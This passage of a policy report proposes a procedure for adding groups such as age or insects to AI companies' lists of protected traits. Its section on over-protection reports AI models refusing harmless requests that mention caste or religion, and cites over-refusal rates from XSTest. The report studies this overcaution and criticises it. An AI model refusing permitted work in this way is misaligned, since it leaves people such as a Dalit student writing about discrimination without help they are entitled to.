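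Neither method is good at finding a missing trait. Omitting care leavers from a spec creates no contradiction, so a search for contradictions won't find the gap. Comparing models would reveal it only if some of them refused to help the letting agency and others agreed. To find such gaps, someone has to suggest the trait and then test it, for example with pairs of requests that differ only in whether the applicant grew up in care. An open list would permit a model to protect care leavers, but only a test like this would show whether it does.

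### When protection turns into refusal

A model can also be so careful about a listed group that it refuses harmless requests. *IndiCASA* reports that Google's Gemma models often wouldn't respond to prompts that mentioned caste or religion directly. Such refusals could make the models look less biased while making them useless to a Dalit student who wants help with an essay about discrimination. The finding comes from informal testing, and the paper gives no refusal rate.

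Automatic filters have made this mistake for years. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues studied a filter for toxic comments that treated harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments in its training data but only 0.5% of all comments, so the filter learned to associate the word itself with toxicity. A filter trained on many examples of abuse about caste could do the same with the word "Dalit" unless its training data also included enough ordinary sentences about Dalits.

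Chatbots can overreact in a similar way. Paul Röttger and colleagues created XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, including absurd but harmless questions that mention real groups. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the set. More recently, Zhang and colleagues found many unnecessary refusals when comparing Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet. Xie and colleagues had to replace the names of companies and models in OpenAI's spec before some commercial models would analyze it in depth.

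Answering against a stereotype can also be a mistake. When the text named people's regions and made the right answer clear, Vedula and colleagues found that several models leaned strongly toward answers that went against the stereotype, with Llama-3.3-70B scoring −0.50. But that model averaged 97% accuracy across the six traits, which would be impossible if half the correct answers about region had fitted the stereotype. At least some of the apparent overcorrection must therefore come from the mix of questions.

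None of this shows that adding an entry to a list causes refusals. Researchers could test whether it does by studying Anthropic's addition of caste in November 2026. They could send Claude harmless requests about caste and matching requests about occupation, and compare refusal rates for models trained before and after the change. They would need to include requests from people describing their own lives, because an overcautious model hurts them most.

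### Which side effects AI companies should expect

Of the problems with listing, coverage bias has the best-supported counterpart in AI. Researchers have tested for gender bias far more than caste bias, and models avoid well-known forms of animal cruelty more reliably than obscure ones. A company that adds only traits with plenty of published evidence will repeat this bias in its list. Over-protection also occurs, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from lists and how much from cautious training in general.

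AI policies could plausibly have an effect like the early felling of pines, though nobody seems to have measured it. The woodpecker rules gave landowners a reason to prevent the conditions that would create a duty. Likewise, an AI company that has to publish or fix every bias it finds could decide not to test for age bias, and a letting agency could stop recording anything that might reveal how its tool treats care leavers. It might help if companies made a promise like Safe Harbor, agreeing not to penalize business customers for problems they find, report and fix themselves.

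A rush before a ban is less likely to matter. Anthropic published its 2026 policy 35 days before it took effect. A dealer can stockpile parrots before a ban, but an agency couldn't stockpile rejections of tenants who hadn't applied yet. It could still have used those days to get Claude to write a screening program that would keep running without Claude. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Anthropic could check by comparing the number of requests for such programs in the weeks before November 12 with the number in an ordinary month.

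## A procedure for updating AI lists, worked through on one proposal

Conservation law and the AI companies' own documents already contain most of what a fair updating procedure would need. The table combines these parts into one procedure. The combination and the deadlines are original to this report, and no company uses them. Days are counted from when a petition arrives.

| Step | Failure it answers | Who does it | Suggested deadline |
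|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public intake, with one form for all the company's lists | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone read their proposal | A listing office of two or three staff | Public reference number within 7 days |
| 2. Screening reply, with reasons for any refusal | Proposals sit unanswered for years | The listing office | Day 30 |
| 3. Evidence file, open to supporters and opponents | Well-studied traits crowd out neglected ones | The listing office, using company records as well | Day 90 |
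| 4. Independent assessment | The people who bear the cost also judge the evidence | Five outsiders whom the company has paid in advance | Day 150 |
| 5. Decision with reasons | The company refuses silently | A named executive | Day 180, or the panel's recommendation takes effect |
| 6. Provisional entry in emergencies | People suffer harm while they wait | The head of the listing office | Within 3 days of a request; expires after 240 days |
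| 7. New wording with behavioral tests | The text changes but the model doesn't, or the model starts refusing too much | Policy and training staff | Day 240 |
| 8. Public log | Nobody can find out when or why an entry changed | The listing office | Within 7 days of each step |
| 9. Review date | Old entries stay after their reasons have gone | The panel | Three years for a broad trait, one for a proxy |
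| 10. Appeal | Mistakes in the evidence survive | Three reviewers who took no part in the assessment | 60 days to file, 60 more to rule |

A provisional entry lasts as long as the ESA's emergency rule, which is also long enough to cover the ordinary timetable.

The fourth step is the most disputed. In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) argue for a court inside the company, with five to seven full-time staff who rule on hard cases and publish their reasons. They think outsiders lack the technical knowledge, and they partly blame part-time membership for the slowness of Meta's Oversight Board, which issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years.

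Their argument is stronger for interpreting a rule than for deciding whom the rule should protect. Ruling on Claude's odd behavior requires knowing how training works, but judging whether older workers need protection mainly requires knowing about older workers. The procedure therefore has outsiders assess the need for protection and the company's own staff handle the wording and tests.

### A petition to add age

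Suppose a charity for older job seekers petitions a company whose discrimination clause is worded like Anthropic's. The charity, the company and their figures are invented, but the studies and laws are real.

The charity asks for "age" in the usage policy and a matching rule in the model spec. Making both requests together should prevent a gap like the one Anthropic left on disability.

On the form, petitioners list five requests that the new entry should stop and five that it should still allow. Newcomers seem to think about rules through practical cases like these. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 people explored two AI bills with an AI tool, and most of the changes they proposed were about how the provisions would apply in practice. The participants rarely opened the sources behind the tool's answers, so the listing office has to check a petition's sources itself.

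The charity also asks for a provisional entry. The office refuses because employers have long turned away older people, and a rushed clause without exceptions would block harmless requests. It might have agreed if a new tool for rejecting all applicants over 50 had spread that week.

### Whether "including" already covers age

The office next has to decide whether age needs an entry at all. The discrimination clause probably covers it already, because Anthropic opens its sections of prohibitions with "This includes", and it can't mean that its list of frauds is complete. A lawyer could still argue that the discrimination list is closed, since Anthropic labels a list in its section on high-risk uses "non-exhaustive examples" and chose not to do the same here.

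The office could therefore close the petition on day 30 by publishing one sentence confirming that age is a protected attribute. That would settle the question for staff who review accounts, but employers wouldn't know which age limits remain acceptable, and a filter built around the eight named traits might still miss age. So the office accepts the petition. If it had refused because age was "already covered", it would have had to publish that interpretation, or the next reader would have the same doubt.

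### What goes into the evidence file

The file starts with a law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which prohibits age discrimination in employment throughout the EU, including in selection criteria. It also counts an instruction to discriminate as discrimination, which is close to the case of an employer who tells a chatbot to reject everyone over 60.

The evidence about models is less clear. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job vacancy and two applicants, and asked which one to call for an interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and behave well. Each version answered 121,600 times across 76 occupations.

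After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. Bone and colleagues also found that 20.1% of applicants over 40 were usually rejected by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of those under 40. Post-training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so skipping it wouldn't be a sensible solution for a company.

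*BiasLab* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It asked ten models whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned toward older ones. The two studies used different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. A model could easily reject a statement that favors the young and still pick the younger of two applicants. For a hiring tool, the choice between applicants is the more relevant evidence, though it is limited because the applicants were short synthetic profiles based on US data and the models were fairly small.

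Neither study tested the invented company's model, so the panel asks the company to repeat the hiring experiment with its own model. The panel also asks how often users request help with excluding people. Suppose staff search 100,000 hiring conversations and find 130 requests to filter by age and nine to filter by religion. The company could hardly argue that requests to filter by age are too rare to justify adding age to a list that already includes religion. It can publish the counts without publishing the conversations.

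The law and the company's records support the change to the usage policy, while the hiring experiments support the change to the model spec.

### What over-protection could cost

People often have good reasons to treat age groups differently. A bar has to check that its staff are legally old enough to serve alcohol, a doctor recommends some vaccines only to older patients, and a football club runs a team for under-12s. A model that learned to avoid every distinction by age would fail to help with any of these tasks.

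Models have made this kind of mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions, half of which had a right answer that depended on recognizing a difference between groups. When they added instructions to be unbiased, like those developers use to reduce prejudice, three of the larger models got worse at recognizing real differences in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. The researchers ran these tests in late 2024, so current models may do better, but the company still has to check.

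A well-worded exception makes the entry easier to justify. Suppose a needless age entry with no exception would do as much harm as wrongly leaving age out. Under the threshold formula, the panel would need to be more than 50% sure that protection was warranted. If an exception cut the harm of a needless entry to a tenth, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

### How to word the exception

European lawmakers faced the same problem. Eurofound, an EU agency, says the ban on age discrimination comes with "extensive possibilities for derogation", or exceptions. The directive containing the ban lets countries allow differences in treatment based on age if a legitimate aim justifies them and the means are appropriate and necessary. Its examples include setting a minimum age or level of experience for a job.

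A company could combine that test with the phrase "does not prohibit", which Anthropic already uses for exceptions elsewhere in its policy:

> This does not prohibit treating people differently by age where doing so serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires, as with school years, pensions, youth sports, discounts, health advice, and minimum ages for alcohol. A preference for younger or older staff is not by itself a legitimate aim.

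A list of exceptions alone would be easier to apply but would miss cases, and the general test alone would leave too much to each reader. Even with both, the model spec needs examples near the boundary:

| Request | What the model should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone who graduated before 1995 | Refuse | The year stands in for age, and the employer gives no aim |
| Advertise a trainee scheme for recent graduates | Help, if people of any age may apply | A 50-year-old can be a recent graduate |
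| Advertise for "digital natives" | Suggest naming the skills instead | The phrase discourages older people |
| Set a maximum age for a job with long training | Help where local law allows it | EU countries may permit limits based on training or on the time left before retirement |

The rule should be a default in the model spec, so that a novelist can still get a speech for a fictional boss who despises anyone over 40.

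### Tests that would show success

The company should set its targets before it trains the model. It needs to measure unfair distinctions and fair ones together, because a model can improve on either by getting worse at the other. Wang and colleagues provide two scores for this. In half of their questions, the right answer names one group. Let A be the number that the model gets right, B the number where it names the wrong group, and C the number where it treats the groups alike. In the other half, the groups should be treated alike, and D and E count the times the model wrongly picks one or the other. Then

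difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

A low difference awareness score means the model misses real differences. A low contextual awareness score means many of the differences the model draws are unjustified. The table shows both scores for invented results on 200 questions of each kind about age.

| Illustrative model | A | B + C | D + E | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
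|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 170 | 30 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Trained on the word "age" alone | 120 | 80 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Trained on the exception and examples too | 168 | 32 | 14 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A company that published only the contextual awareness score could present the second model as a success, even though that model now gets 80 questions about legitimate differences wrong. The third model is the one to release.

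The company should also run its model as a screening tool on pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year, because multiple-choice answers don't show how the model acts. Brazilek and colleagues make the same point about tests of animal welfare, most of which measure what a model writes and not what it does when it has tools. Reasonable targets, for illustration, might be a callback gap of under one percentage point and help with at least 98% of legitimate requests. If the model misses a target, the company can publish the shortfall, as Askell and colleagues promise to do when Claude's behavior departs from its constitution.

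### From the decision to the appeal

The panel recommends both changes, and the executive accepts them on day 170. If the executive had refused, the log would have had to include the panel's recommendation and the reasons for overriding it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests a similar commitment, under which Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes and say publicly if it overrode either of them.

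The log should also record what people still disagree about. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision includes the minority's wording alongside the main text. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves a question open, for example because countries' laws conflict. The ban on rejecting people for their age could count as settled, while maximum hiring ages would be underdetermined, since even EU countries may set them differently.

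The entry gets a review date three years away, but the review will also need evidence. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) looked for US safety and environmental rules that scheduled revisions and planned how to gather the knowledge needed for them, and found few. A good example is the national air-quality standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency must review every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee, though it has often been late. The invented company would have to start recording refusals and callback gaps now for the panel to have anything to review in three years.

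On day 200 a staffing firm appeals. It shows that the panel counted 40 of the 130 age requests twice, and that none of the test questions covered trainee schemes. The reviewers correct the count to 90, which is still ten times the figure for religion, and order new test questions. The entry stays in the policy with a note about the appeal. The firm can't argue that the rule will cost it money, because it could have added that to the evidence file before the decision.

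### A harder petition, about insects

Suppose a group asks the same company to confirm that "animals" includes insects. Anthropic's policy forbids facilitating violence against animals and glorifying cruelty to them, but doesn't define "animals". Intake and screening work as before, and the office accepts the petition because biologists count insects as animals while many laws don't.

The evidence file also records that the UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* leaves insects out. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*, which the government updated in April 2026, presents the Act's list as reflecting the latest scientific evidence. In *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, Jowitt (2022) considers the exclusion of most invertebrates notable because research increasingly suggests that they are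 sentient. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) applied Birch's eight criteria to insects and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six. There was less evidence for larvae, the stage that most fly farmers raise.

At the assessment step, the panel no longer gives a clear answer. Suppose one member puts the chance that flies can suffer at 40% and another puts it at 2%. They have read the same experiments but disagree about whether behavior can be evidence of feeling in so small a brain. British law doesn't solve this, and the official *Commentary on provisions of Act* doesn't explain how sure a minister has to be that an invertebrate is sentient before adding it to the Act.

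The company may still be able to decide, because the threshold depends on the wording. These thresholds are illustrations:

| What the entry would forbid | Threshold | Member at 40% | Member at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorifying the torment of insects for fun | 1% | Add | Add |
| Designing insect farms without regard to welfare | 10% | Add | Don't add |
| Any violence against insects, including pest control | 50% | Don't add | Don't add |

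So the panel can agree on a narrow entry even if its members disagree about flies. They may also disagree about how serious the harm is. One fly's pain may matter very little, but farms raise so many insects that their total pain could outweigh almost any loss to people.

The log's labels don't fit either. Beltoft and colleagues use "contested" only for disagreements about values, not for factual disputes that evidence could settle. Whether a fly can suffer is largely a factual question, but nobody knows what evidence would settle it. The log needs a fourth label, such as "unresolved", like the IUCN's data-deficient category.

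The tests in step 7 could show that the model no longer writes jokes about pulling the wings off flies, but not whether any fly was better off. The review date still works, but the panel should also reopen the question early if someone publishes a better experiment. Insects can't appeal, so any appeal on their behalf depends on a human group having the money and interest to file it.

A petition to protect other companies' AI models would be even harder, since half of Birch's criteria don't apply to software. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes Anthropic's view that some questions about AI sentience "may never be fully resolved". If so, the panel could repeat its review every year without getting closer to an answer.

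### Floods and organized campaigns

A company that promises to answer every petition may soon receive more than it can read. US regulators had this problem before chatbots were common. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet rules were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student generated 7.7 million.

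Beltoft and colleagues simulated a flood of this kind. In their model, 1,000 citizens propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of 50 can handle 20 items a round. Attackers who filed needless challenges got few harmful provisions into the document, but they kept the committee from getting to many honest submissions. Averaged over all levels of attack, only 40% of harmless proposals got in, and the queue reached 2,737 items after 100 rounds.

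That queue follows almost directly from the chosen numbers. Citizens' 20 proposals a round already fill the committee's capacity, so every challenge lengthens the queue. Even without attackers, the queue reached 465. The simulation is therefore a good argument for matching capacity to demand, but it can't predict how a real company would cope.

The best defense is to give no weight to the number of petitions. If 10,000 people ask for age to be added, the office should merge their petitions, keep any new evidence and publish one answer. Darmon and Reed suggest a simpler screen, under which an issue would be considered only after enough users had flagged it. That would shut out small groups such as care leavers, and anyone with a few thousand fake accounts could get past it.

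A model could do the merging, but OpenAI warns in its work on public input that people may find an update process with many automated parts hard to interpret, and may not accept its results as legitimate. So a person should sign each refusal, even if a model drafted it.

Even when petitions are merged, a well-funded group can still write the best one. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), repeat participants who can afford technical work dominate the comment process at US agencies. The paper suggests that AI could help ordinary people put their views in a form that officials can use. A company could offer such help through its own chatbot, but petitioners might reasonably distrust advice from the company they are petitioning, so paying a few independent advisers would be safer.

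### The company keeps the final say

The executive in step 5 can refuse anything, and the company can abolish the procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that rules for AI need public adoption, published reasons and public procedures for amendment, and that without these an AI constitution looks like "ceremony". Beltoft and colleagues also worry about ceremony and admit that it is hard to prevent by design. Their simulation doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the developers on the committee are honest. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, almost nothing harmful passed, but only because they could outvote everyone else.

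Under this procedure, the company keeps its power but has to explain its decisions, and an executive who does nothing loses the right to refuse. To bind the company, someone outside it would need power over it. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a randomly chosen council of citizens approve a small set of model constitutions, and that AI companies adopt one to qualify for federal contracts.

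A government could use contracts to require a fair procedure instead of particular content. That would probably raise fewer free-speech problems in the United States, where, according to an article in Lawfare, regulators are likely to try to confine models to certain values and perspectives. If a government could require a company to add "age" to its list, it could also require the company to delete "caste".

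### Speed

The procedure takes at most eight months, though a company that can change its list in a day may still resent it. The company can also add an entry on its own initiative at any time, as long as it logs the reason and sets a review date. The full timetable matters most for refusals and deletions, where a fast decision is more likely to hurt people who had no warning. OpenAI wants its model spec to be easy to revise without becoming "an unstable moving target", and a fixed route for changes would also help with that.

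Under this procedure, staff will spend weeks on petitions that fail, and a small company might not be able to afford a panel. Several companies could share one, since the evidence about age is much the same for all of them, and each could still make its own decision.

### Countries that disagree

A worldwide list has to cover places where people disagree about who deserves protection. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default can satisfy everyone across some cultural divides, and it suggests that future work could define several defaults. Voting on one list for the whole world wouldn't solve this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a publicly sourced constitution involves a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even for users who rejected them.

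A company could instead keep a common list and let regional panels add to it but not remove anything. An Indian panel could add tribe, for example, and a British one could add care experience. Maximum hiring ages could follow local law. This works well when regions differ on details.

It doesn't work when a government that punishes gay people wants sexual orientation off the list. Beltoft and colleagues would give minority wording the same standing as the main text, but they also treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start. Protecting sexual orientation would presumably be one of these, so the regional panel would never vote on it. That is the right result, but the company has to choose it before the procedure begins and may lose a market by doing so.
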